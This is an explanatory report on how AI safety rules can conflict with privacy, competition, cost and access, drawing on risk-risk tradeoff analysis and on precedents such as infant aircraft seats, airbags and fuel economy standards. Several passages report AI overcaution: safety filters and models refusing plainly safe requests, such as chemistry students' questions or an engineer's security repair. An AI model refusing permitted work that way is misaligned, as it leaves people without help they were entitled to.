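# When AI safety requirements conflict with other public policy goals

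## What is a conflict between AI safety and another public goal?

Rules that make artificial intelligence (AI) safer can work against other things the public wants, such as privacy, competition between companies, low costs, energy saving and quick access to useful systems. Regulators of medicines, cars and chemicals faced the same problem long before AI, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

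An AI system that ranks emergency calls helps decide who gets an ambulance first. If a law requires the operator to log the system's activity, investigators can trace the error when a caller dies waiting. But the logs also hold private details that callers gave, such as an overdose, a violent husband or a miscarriage. A thief who copies the logs, or an employee who reads them out of curiosity, can harm people the law is meant to protect.

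The harm that a rule aims to reduce is its *target risk*. Here it is a fatal ranking error that happens again because nobody traced it. A *countervailing risk* is a harm that the rule itself creates or increases, such as the exposure of callers' secrets, since there would be less to steal without the duty to log. An *ancillary benefit* is a good effect that the rule was not written to produce. For example, the ambulance service might learn from the same logs that callers with a foreign accent wait longer. *Risk-risk tradeoff analysis* systematically compares a rule's reduction in the target risk with the countervailing risks it brings.

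In this case, privacy conflicts with one requirement in one design, not necessarily with safety in general. An operator who logged only the system's scores, and not the callers' words, would expose much less about them, but investigators might also learn less from the log. How much less they would learn is a factual question, and many disputes over AI rules depend on questions like this.

### Which rules exist in December 2026

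An *oversight requirement* is a legal duty, meant to make AI safer, to test a system before release, log what it does, monitor it for misuse, report incidents, have a person review its decisions, or keep it off the market. Fewer of these duties are in force today than the amount of AI lawmaking suggests. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but finds that AI laws cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems.

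The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its heaviest duties fall on *high-risk systems*, meaning AI that serves as a safety part in products such as lifts, or that helps decide matters such as hiring, credit and the ranking of emergency calls. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

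The postponement did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Since 2 August 2025, a company that knows it is developing one of the most advanced models has had to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly those large enough to harm society as a whole. The Commission could not punish anyone in the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand information, examine a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission still prefers to try technical talks with the companies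 first.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the largest must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. According to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents under it.

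No federal statute puts comparable duties on frontier developers, and existing federal measures are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to allow for this period in their release schedules. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force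 set deadlines for the commitment, which remains nonbinding. The deadline for hiring outside auditors is the end of this month, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A Senate draft bill would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

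### Which requirement runs against which goal

Each filled cell below names one way a requirement can set back a goal. A dash means that no conflict of any size is obvious. "Agreed slowdowns" are pacts between rival companies to hold back training or release. *Antitrust law*, which Europeans call competition law, is the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition.

| Requirement | Privacy | Competition | Cost | Early access to benefits | Energy saving |
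|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Bias checks need data on ethnicity or health | Small firms spread the expense over fewer sales | Evaluators and computing time | Release waits for results | Test runs use computing power |
| Logging | Records hold private conversations | — | Storage and security | — | — |
| Monitoring for misuse | Staff or software read users' messages | Developers who publish a model's files cannot watch its users | Reviewers and filters | Filters refuse harmless requests | A second model may check every answer |
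| Human review | Reviewers see personal files | — | Wages | Decisions take longer | — |
| Limits on release | Identity checks on users | Approved customers get a head start on rivals | Lost sales | Patients and researchers wait | — |
| Agreed slowdowns | — | Pacts between rivals can break antitrust law | Idle staff and equipment | Every useful system arrives later | — |

The cells are not weighted by importance, so a company's bill for storing logs and a patient's wait for a diagnostic tool each fill one cell, though few people would treat them alike. Some rows also don't correspond to a law. None of the measures above requires anyone to join a slowdown, so companies would have to agree to one themselves, which makes antitrust the most important cell in that row.

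Testing an AI system for discrimination can conflict with privacy. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups alike, the tester has to know who belongs to which group, and European data protection law gives that information its strictest protection. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, extends the permission to other providers and to organisations that use the systems, where the use is strictly necessary. The legislators therefore accepted some loss of privacy in exchange for some protection against discrimination.

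The energy column has little in it, partly because much writing on AI policy covers energy separately or not at all. Curl and Rozenshtein, for instance, survey only harms from the use of AI and leave out environmental harms. They do find tensions that the table has no column for. For example, a measure that spreads AI development over many companies may make enforcement harder, because a regulator has more developers to watch.

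### Real conflicts, bad drafting and complaints

People use "conflict" to describe different situations. In a real conflict, achieving more of one goal means achieving less of the other, however well the rule is written. The clearest example is mathematical and comes from rules against biased decisions.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whom its system predicts will default. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would default. Group B also has 100, of whom 20 would. In each group, the system flags 60 percent of the future defaulters, and 60 percent of the people it flags would default. In group A, it catches 30 defaulters and flags 50 people, so the lender wrongly refuses 20 of the 50 reliable applicants, or 40 percent. In group B, it catches 12 defaulters and flags 20 people, so the lender wrongly refuses 8 of the 80 reliable applicants, or 10 percent. A regulator who insists on equal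 rates of wrong refusal must give up one of the other two equalities. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups default at the same rate. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another.

Most conflicts over AI are less strict than this, because technology can change them. Consider a filter that scores every request to a chatbot for danger and blocks those above a cut-off. If the company lowers the cut-off, the filter blocks more requests for help with explosives, but also more questions from chemistry students. Curl and Rozenshtein cite tests in which models refused plainly safe requests because they mentioned a sensitive topic. The conflict is real as long as the company uses that filter, but a more accurate one would stop more of the dangerous requests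 and fewer of the harmless ones. A design change that lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk is called a *risk-superior move*.

When a rule could serve one goal better without harming the other, the problem is its drafting. The EU's legislators have acknowledged problems of this kind in the AI Act. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, they write that late technical standards and late national arrangements made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Late standards could raise a company's costs without making anyone safer. Where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission may now switch off the matching duty in the AI Act, so that the maker does not have to meet both. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, because the old one risked covering systems that merely add convenience.

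But cheaper rules are not always better drafted. The amendments also replace a duty to *ensure* that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that *support* their learning, and it is unclear whether workers will end up knowing as much. The postponement leaves the listed high-risk uses without their main duties for sixteen months longer than planned. At least that part of the relief seems to simply trade safety for lower costs, despite the preamble's assurances that protection will not fall.

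Some conflicts exist mainly in the complaints of people who dislike a rule. Critics of state AI laws often object that differing duties across states cost companies money without adding safety. But California's and New York's frontier AI laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share one definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Their deadlines for incident reports differ, but a company that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets the 15-day one, so the second law probably adds little cost. The objection may still hold for the many other state laws, which differ much more.

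People with a stake in a rule can still be right about its effects. The June executive order was a scaled-back version of one that President Trump had planned to sign on 21 May. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Such calls are evidence of who disliked the broader order, but not of how much or how little harm it would have done. People who favour a rule also have reasons to play down its harms. The useful questions for both camps are how the harm would come about, how large it would be, and whether another draft of the rule would avoid it.

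### When the goals agree

A safety rule sometimes serves another public goal as well. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban serves both safety and privacy, because the AI harm it reduces is an invasion of privacy.

Even so, the agreement covers only those two goals. The legislators acknowledge that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that its narrow scope justifies this. Enforcing the ban can also conflict with privacy, even though the ban itself protects it. To stop users who get round the safeguards, a company that runs an image generator may have to monitor how people use it, and the preamble adds that this monitoring must comply fully with privacy law.

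### Mallaby's trilemma

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who has written a book on the AI laboratory DeepMind, makes the broader claim that a government cannot maximise national, economic and societal security at once. He argued this in a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs* and again in a June interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. In the interview he describes the three aims as staying ahead of China, keeping innovation alive and calming an anxious public, and says that Washington's piecemeal measures will not reconcile them.

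The term is familiar from international economics, where a government cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest-rate policy at the same time, and must give one up. Mallaby's version is much weaker, since he says only that the aims conflict in certain respects. He would still accept a trade-off between them. He fears the spread of dangerous models to criminals and terrorists more than a narrower American lead, so he would ease the controls on chip exports to China somewhat if that secured an agreement with Beijing.

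But even if three goals cannot all be maximized at once, a policy may still be able to improve on all of them, and Mallaby's own account of American policy suggests as much. He writes that in the spring of 2026 the government took control of Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong ability to attack computer systems. It later allowed a wider release and then told the company to pull the model, while OpenAI, which also had a powerful hacking model, got no such order. It is hard to see which of the three goals this served. Mallaby proposes instead a federal authority that tests every frontier model before release, as agencies do for aircraft and medicines, and he blames its absence on a lack of political will. Such an authority might well do better on all three goals than these improvised decisions did. It would still delay some releases, and how much innovation would be lost depends on how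 long the delays lasted and what people would have done with the models in the meantime.

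## How does risk-risk tradeoff analysis work?

Mallaby's testing authority would delay some releases, and somebody would have to weigh the harm from those delays against the harm from the attacks it prevented. Regulators already have a method for such comparisons. John Graham, a policy analyst then at Harvard, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke, set it out in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies on subjects such as drinking water, pesticides and drugs for schizophrenia. Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

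### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort risk tradeoffs into four types, according to whether the countervailing risk is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Risk offset*: after a ban on the sweetener cyclamate, a suspected cause of cancer, people turned to saccharin, which studies also linked to cancer | *Risk transfer*: recycling car batteries keeps lead away from the public but exposes workers and neighbours at the smelter |
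| **Different kind of harm** | *Risk substitution*: less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer but lets infections spread | *Risk transformation*: police chase a suspect to prevent his next crime and kill a bystander |

*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, collects the sweetener, water and battery cases, among others, from earlier literature. The police chase case comes from *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998), which cites a count for California in 1994. Of 8,074 chases, 1,983 ended in collisions, which killed 39 people, including 12 bystanders.

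Each kind of tradeoff needs a different judgment. In an offset, the analyst can subtract the cancers a policy causes from those it prevents. In a substitution, she has to decide how many infections are as bad as one cancer. A transfer raises a question of fairness, since the smelter's neighbours bear a risk so that others can avoid it. A transformation raises both problems.

Graham and Wiener leave out one kind of harm, the ill health that may follow when a costly rule makes people poorer. They reason that any government spending can have this effect, so it is not specific to safety rules.

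### The weighing

Analysts then have to compare the risks. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, lists what they should look at: how probable each harm is, how many people it affects, how severe it is, how uncertain the evidence is, what type of harm it is, when it occurs, and how fairly it is distributed. The first three can go into a formula:

Net gain = p₁ × n₁ × s₁ − (p₂ × n₂ × s₂ + p₃ × n₃ × s₃ + …)

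Here *p* is the change the rule makes in each person's chance of harm, *n* is the number of people affected, and *s* is the severity of the harm. The terms numbered 1 describe the target risk, and the others describe the countervailing risks. If every harm is a death, *s* is always 1 and the formula counts lives.

The remaining factors are harder to multiply. Because the numbers are uncertain, each becomes a range. If one harm comes now and another in thirty years, the analyst must decide whether to give the later one less weight. The analyst also can't calculate whether it is fair to save ten people by endangering five others.

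### Should infants have their own seats on aircraft?

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap. Safety advocates have long wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a separate seat with a child restraint, which is clearly safer in a crash. But families would usually have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead. Driving is more dangerous than flying on most trips.

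Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated both sides of the tradeoff. They estimated that children under two board aircraft 6.5 million times a year. On average, 27.7 passengers died for every 100 million boardings, and 30 percent of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, the only ones in which a restraint could help. They assumed that in those crashes an infant on a lap has 1.25 times the average passenger's risk of death, and an infant in a restraint has half the average risk. A restraint therefore lowers the infant's risk by 0.75 times the average passenger's. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.4 deaths prevented a year. For a single infant on a single flight, the chance of death falls by about one in 16 million.

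The countervailing risk can be estimated by assuming that all of these families drive instead. The paper estimates 300 extra miles on the road for each boarding avoided, or 1.95 billion miles a year. At the national rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, that would mean 29 deaths. The paper raises the rate by half because these cars carry more people than average, then cuts it by about 70 percent because parents of infants tend to drive sober and on safe roads. This brings the number to about 13. The families would also avoid air crashes, which removes 5.4 deaths a year if each party has three people. The net increase is about 7.5 deaths.

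Since 0.4 is 5.4 percent of 7.5, the mandate causes more deaths than it prevents once more than 5.4 percent of the families switch to driving. That threshold rises to about 13 percent if the average detour is 200 miles and falls to about 1 percent if the parents drive no more safely than other people. Newman and colleagues thought it unlikely to exceed 15 percent under any reasonable assumptions.

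Newman and colleagues did not estimate how many families would switch from flying to driving, and most of the dispute was about that number. In a 1995 report to Congress, the FAA used economic modelling to predict that about 20 percent would. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, thought this estimate was too high, and it later put a child-restraint mandate on its list of most wanted safety improvements. The American Academy of Pediatrics policy statement *Restraint use on aircraft* also called for a mandate. It dismissed the worry that families would drive instead, saying no data supported it, but Newman and colleagues disputed that claim.

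The FAA decided in 2005 not to require child restraints for children under 2 on planes, according to the Associated Press's *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) confirmed that position with new figures. Restraints could have saved three infants in the previous 32 years and none in the last 17, so the agency assumed that a mandate would save at most one life in 10 to 15 years. A mandate would also raise the cost of an average family's trip by 45 percent. The FAA assumed that a third of families would then drive instead of fly on trips under 500 miles, and a smaller share on longer trips, for an overall share of 14 percent. These families would drive an extra 6.4 billion miles in ten years, and at 11.3 deaths per billion miles, 72 more people would die.

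The 14 percent is an assumption. The FAA derived it mainly from the share of travellers who already drive, and admitted that nobody knew precisely how a higher air fare affects the choice between plane and car. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. If 14 percent of families switching to driving causes 72 deaths, then about one family in 500 switching would cancel the single life saved. It is hard to believe that a 45 percent price rise would lead fewer families than that to switch. The threshold is much lower than in the 2003 paper mainly because flying had become much safer, which left fewer deaths for the restraints to prevent.

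The factors outside the formula are less one-sided. Investigators can name the three infants who died, but nobody could show that a particular road victim would otherwise have flown. The people who gain and the people who lose are also only partly the same. Some of the 72 would be infants, which makes the tradeoff partly an offset, but others would be parents, siblings, and people hit by the family's car, which makes it partly a transfer. An airline arguably owes more to an infant in its care than to strangers on a motorway. That is a reason to give some deaths more weight than others, but the weight would have to be enormous to reverse a ratio of 72 to one.

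### Risk-superior moves

The comparison so far has only two options, a mandate and no mandate, but Graham and Wiener want analysts to look for others. Wiener's 1998 article illustrates this with a graph that has protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. A curve joins the best combinations that present technology and budgets allow. A regulator who moves along the curve gains protection against one risk and loses protection against the other, whereas a risk-superior move pushes the whole curve outward.

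For infants on aircraft, the FAA's 1995 report already included such a move. An airline could let a family use the neighbouring seat for the infant whenever the flight had one to spare. The infant would get a restraint, the family would pay nothing extra and so have no reason to drive, and the airline would lose no fare. According to Newman and colleagues, this did far better than a mandate in the FAA's modelling. It does nothing on full flights, though, and by 2011 US airlines were filling 83 percent of their seats.

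A design can reduce one risk while creating another. A harness that fastens an infant to the parent's seat belt would help in turbulence, but in a crash the adult's body could crush the child against the seat in front. The FAA therefore did not approve such harnesses for take-off and landing.

A risk-superior move usually takes money or time to develop, and the formula doesn't show where to look for one. Analysts can also avoid a hard choice by assuming that somebody will invent such a move, but the regulator still has to decide what to do until it exists.

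### Why Wiener compares regulators to doctors

Doctors call an illness or injury *iatrogenic* if treatment caused it. Wiener applies the word to the harm that regulators cause while trying to protect people. He cites a Harvard study of over 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that 3.7 percent of hospital stays led to an injury from the care itself. About one in seven of those injuries was fatal. The sensible response is to count the injuries, find out which treatments cause them and change those treatments, rather than close the hospitals.

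Doctors took a long time to accept that they could harm their patients. In 1843, the doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr. published evidence that childbed fever was contagious and that doctors were spreading it, and the profession was hostile to him for decades. Wiener thinks that regulators are at a similar stage, and that they react to talk of side effects as if it questioned their good intentions. He thinks they should maximise the difference between the harm they prevent and the harm they cause, and stop analysing when further study costs more than the mistakes it would avoid. He rejects both ignoring side effects and the rule "do no harm", which would forbid most useful treatment.

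The comparison with medicine also helps explain why regulators miss side effects. A heart specialist may overlook what a drug does to the kidneys, and an agency that Congress created to clean the air may overlook what its rules do to road safety. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the 1995 book, Esty says its most powerful explanation is that the people who bear a countervailing risk are often scattered and unorganised, so nobody speaks for them when an agency writes the rule. Esty finds the book's diagnosis convincing but its advice to "treat the whole patient" too abstract to be useful.

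The analogy fails in one way that matters for transfers. A patient who suffers a drug's side effects has usually agreed to take the drug and also gets its benefits, but the family in the other car never agreed to the risk.

Wiener thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, and he warned that some alleged tradeoffs were exaggerated. For example, critics of asbestos removal overstate its danger to the workers who do it when they don't subtract the danger those workers would face in other jobs.

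### Side effects that help

In 2002, the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz used the medical comparison to criticize the method, noting that drugs have good side effects as well as bad ones. Doctors first used aspirin for pain and fever, and now also use it to prevent heart attacks. Thalidomide, notorious for causing birth defects, later proved effective against a painful complication of leprosy. Safety rules can have good side effects too. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looks only for countervailing risks will miss these ancillary benefits and judge rules to be worse than they are.

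Rascoff and Revesz traced the omission of unplanned benefits to politics. Risk tradeoff analysis spread during two periods of hostility to regulation, the Reagan presidency and the Republican Congress elected in 1994. Where laws forbade agencies to weigh a rule's costs, opponents could cite its harmful side effects on health instead. Bills in Congress during the 1990s would have required agencies to report the new risks their rules created, but not the unplanned benefits.

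Graham and Wiener gave a reason to expect regulation to have fewer helpful side effects than harmful ones. An organised group can press an agency to shift a risk from itself onto people who are not represented in the decision, but no comparable pressure produces accidental benefits. Officials who noticed such a benefit would either demand political support from the people who enjoyed it or trim the rule so that nobody received it without giving that support.

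Rascoff and Revesz answered each step of this argument. They pointed out that it covers only transfers and transformations, because no group would lobby to replace one of its own risks with another. Several groups usually fight over a rule, so those who would lose from it are absent less often than the argument implies. A group that wants a rule also has good reason to prefer a version with extra benefits, because the people who gain from them become allies. Finally, officials often cannot remove a side benefit and have little reason to try. For example, a strict limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations also cuts greenhouse gases, and nobody could remove that effect while keeping the limit.

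This seems the better argument, though it shows only that nobody has good grounds for expecting one kind of side effect to be rarer, not that the two are equally common. An analyst still has to look for both when assessing any particular rule.

As a remedy, they proposed *ancillary benefit analysis*, which means looking for a rule's helpful side effects as well as its harmful ones. They wanted agencies to do this when first writing a rule, because they expected little help from White House reviewers, who had mostly pressed for weaker rules, or from the courts, where established doctrines of judicial review favoured a rule's opponents. They thought that any general law Congress passed on the subject should treat both kinds of side effect the same way.

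In reply, Wiener has pointed out that the 1995 book already asked analysts to count both. Rascoff and Revesz had acknowledged that the book mentioned helpful side effects, but the book had also predicted that they would be the less common kind. The disagreement about principle did not last long in any case. In 2003 the White House issued new instructions for regulatory analysis under Graham's own name, as Wiener, in *Gotta Catch 'em All*, recalls. They told agencies to consider important ancillary benefits as well as countervailing risks. The formula then needs another term:

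Net gain = target risk reduction + ancillary benefits − countervailing risks

Wiener accepts this with provisos. An agency must not count a benefit that it has already credited to another rule. It should ask whether a separate rule would produce the same benefit at a lower cost. And because people go unprotected while an agency studies a rule, it should focus its analysis on the side effects that could change which option is best.

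The child-seat case passes this test. Newman and colleagues list possible benefits that they left out, such as fewer injuries in turbulence, more room and calmer parents. Including these would make the mandate look somewhat better, but they could hardly outweigh the 72 deaths and about 1,400 additional serious injuries that the FAA estimated it would cause on the roads in ten years.

Official agreement has not always led to even-handed practice. Wiener cites an example from Revesz and his co-author Michael Livermore, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the first Trump administration treated indirect effects inconsistently, each time in a way that favoured deregulation. When the EPA reconsidered limits on mercury from power stations, it sought to leave out the benefits of the cut in fine particles that the same limits produced. When it relaxed fuel economy standards, it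 counted an indirect gain in road safety.

### How often is the alarm false?

Some critics attacked the examples as well as the accounting. In 2008, Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner argued with Graham and Wiener in the *Journal of Risk Research* about what risk-risk tradeoffs imply for the *precautionary principle*, the idea that regulators may act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. The case for precaution is weaker if it often creates new dangers or targets dangers that turn out not to exist.

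In a 2007 article in *Risk Analysis*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined 88 cases in which somebody had alleged that regulators acted on a danger that did not exist. The allegation was correct in only four: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. In the other cases, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, the government had never regulated, or the complaint was really about a tradeoff. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in a 2013 chapter on false alarms in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

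Saccharin is also the countervailing risk in the sweetener example above. People who cited it as proof that the cyclamate ban had backfired were relying on a danger that later research did not confirm in humans. Countervailing risks deserve the same scrutiny as target risks, but analysts who are keen to find them may scrutinize them less.

But the count is weak evidence of how common countervailing risks are. The 88 cases are ones critics chose to complain about, not a sample of all regulation, so four in 88 is not regulators' error rate. A rule can also do more harm than good even when the risk it targets is real. Infants held on laps are in danger, for example, but a mandate would probably still have caused more deaths than it prevented. Hansen and his co-authors did show that critics' lists of regulatory blunders are unreliable unless someone checks each entry, and Wiener had said much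 the same about his own list in 1998.

### When the benefits have no price

Analysts often express both sides of the tradeoff in money so that they can compare health effects with a company's expenses. By January 2026, the EPA had stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), which cause heart and lung disease and early deaths. The change came with a rule on emissions from gas turbines, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The EPA still estimated the industry's costs in dollars, at about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch. The agency promised to keep estimating the quantity of emissions and to return to money values once it trusts the models enough.

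The agency explained that its earlier figures gave a false sense of precision. Under President Biden, for example, it had said that a dollar spent on reducing fine particles could bring up to $77 in health benefits, according to Newsday. The research institute Resources for the Future objected in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency was attacking peer-reviewed methods it had used for decades.

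The EPA has a point that a single figure can be falsely precise, but the usual remedy is to give a range. Newman and colleagues were very unsure how many infants a mandate would save, so they published a range of 0.05 to 1.6 deaths prevented a year. Though wide, the range was enough to show that the benefit was small. Wiener argues that leaving out an important effect can be a bigger mistake than estimating it badly. When only one side of a tradeoff has a dollar figure, readers tend to treat the missing figure as zero.

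Even if an agency doesn't trust any estimate of a rule's benefit, it can still calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. Around 2000, the EPA valued one prevented death at about $6 million. At that value, the turbine rule would cover its yearly cost by preventing four deaths a year. At today's higher value, it would need to prevent fewer.

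## What did car regulators do when a rule saved some lives and cost others?

The child-seat mandate never took effect, so its side effects were only forecast. Airbag and fuel economy rules did take effect, and American regulators had to deal with the deaths that resulted from them.

### Airbags that killed children

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for American cars. In the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore a seat belt, so the agency wanted a device that would protect people who didn't buckle up. Its crash test put an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a car that hit a wall at 30 miles an hour. To stop the dummy before it reached the steering wheel, an airbag had to fill in about a twentieth of a second.

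The Reagan administration dropped an early version of the requirement in 1981. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the administration had not given adequate reasons, and in 1984 NHTSA issued a new rule that let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

An airbag powerful enough to stop an unbelted man can also kill someone very close to it when it opens. An unbelted child slides towards the dashboard when the driver brakes. A rear-facing infant seat puts the baby's head a few inches from the airbag cover, and a short driver sits close to the wheel. Many people in these positions died in slow crashes they would otherwise have survived.

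Engineers knew about the danger well before the mandate. Lawrence Patrick and Gerald Nyquist published a paper on airbags and the "out-of-position child" in 1972, and General Motors later tested bags on animals. NHTSA knew of the problem in 1984 but left automakers to design around it and required no test with a child-sized dummy.

Wiener cites the agency's count from January 1997. Driver airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 saved for each one killed. Passenger airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or about five saved for each child killed. If each adult saved had 40 years left to live and each child killed had 70, passenger airbags saved only about three years of life for each year lost. Driver airbags were clearly worth having, but passenger airbags were a much closer call, and they largely shifted risk from adults to children.

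NHTSA also used different methods for the two sides of that count, investigating suspected airbag deaths one at a time but estimating the lives saved by comparing death rates. Graham, in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, calls the people a rule saves "statistical lives", whose names nobody may ever learn. With airbags, unlike in the child-seat debate, the people who could be named were the rule's victims.

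### Six responses in ten years

NHTSA tried several remedies, and they asked very different things of car owners.

| Year | Response | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Warning against rear-facing infant seats in front of an airbag | Parents had to hear it and follow it |
| 1995 | Permission for off-switches in vehicles without a usable back seat | Few vehicles qualified |
| 1996 | Prominent warning labels, with advice to put children in the back | Parents had to follow it on every trip |
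| 1997 | Permission for makers to fit less powerful bags | Older cars kept the strong ones |
| 1998 | Off-switches in other cars, for owners who applied | An adult with the bag off lost its protection |
| 2000 | Advanced airbag rule, with tests on dummies of infants, small children and small women | Makers had until 2006 to fit them in all new cars |

Moving children to the back seat was the easiest remedy, because parents could do it the same day in cars that already had the dangerous bags. Less powerful bags protected children whose parents never read the warning label. To allow them, NHTSA let carmakers replace the wall crash test with a gentler one. Advanced bags go further, for example by sensing a child's weight and not inflating, or by inflating with less force.

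Wiener used airbags in 1998 to illustrate the difference between a plain tradeoff and a risk-superior move. He expected weaker bags to kill fewer children but also save fewer adults, and only a "smart" bag to improve on both. But when NHTSA later compared deaths in cars with the old bags and the weaker, redesigned ones, it found that far fewer children died and that adults were about as safe as before. One likely reason is that about 60 percent of people wore belts by the mid-1990s, so the unbelted man in the agency's test had become less typical, and the tradeoff it was defending rested partly on outdated information about drivers.

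Over the longer run, frontal airbags saved far more people than they killed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to them, nearly 90 percent in vehicles built before 1998. NHTSA estimates that they had saved about 50,000 people by 2017. Repealing the requirement in 1997 would have ended the children's deaths in new cars, but many more adults would have died than children would have been saved. Redesigning the airbags was clearly better, though it took time. The first child died in 1993, weaker airbags arrived in the 1998 models, and not all new cars had advanced airbags until 2006.

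Monitoring worked because the harm was easy to trace. When a child died in a parking-lot collision that opened the airbag but did little other damage, investigators had little doubt about the cause. The AI incident reports that California and New York require would not produce a similar record of the harm done by safety rules, because they cover dangerous events involving the models. If a safety filter refuses to help a hospital's engineer repair a security flaw, and a thief then exploits that flaw, the developer does not have to report it.

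Carmakers had warned of the danger to children in the 1970s, but they were fighting the mandate at the time, so the warning was easy to dismiss as an excuse. After the deaths, carmakers blamed the government's crash test, which used an unbelted male dummy. Safety groups blamed the carmakers and pointed to designs that could pass the same test with less danger to children. Both were partly right. The test rewarded powerful air bags but did not reward carmakers for protecting children.

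### Fuel economy and lighter cars

Fuel economy standards are the closest precedent for a conflict between safety and energy saving. Congress created them in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, and set a target of 27.5 miles per gallon for each maker's average new car by 1985. The standards were meant to save oil, and the risk was that they would cause more deaths on the road.

Makers could improve their engines, build lighter cars, or sell more of the small cars they already had. Suppose a maker sells equal numbers of a large car that gets 25 mpg and a small one that gets 30. The law bases a maker's average on the fuel each car uses per mile, so this maker averages 27.3 mpg and fails. If it cuts the price of the small car until 55% of buyers choose it, the average rises to 27.5 and the maker passes without improving either car.

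Smaller cars protect their occupants less, partly because they are lighter. When a 4,000-pound car and a 2,000-pound car, each travelling at 30 miles an hour, collide head-on and lock together, the wreck moves at 10 miles an hour in the heavy car's direction. The heavy car slows by 20 miles an hour, while the light one goes from 30 forwards to 10 backwards, a change of 40, which puts its occupants in much greater danger. A lighter car is also less dangerous to the people it hits, so the effect of lighter cars on total deaths depends on which cars become lighter.

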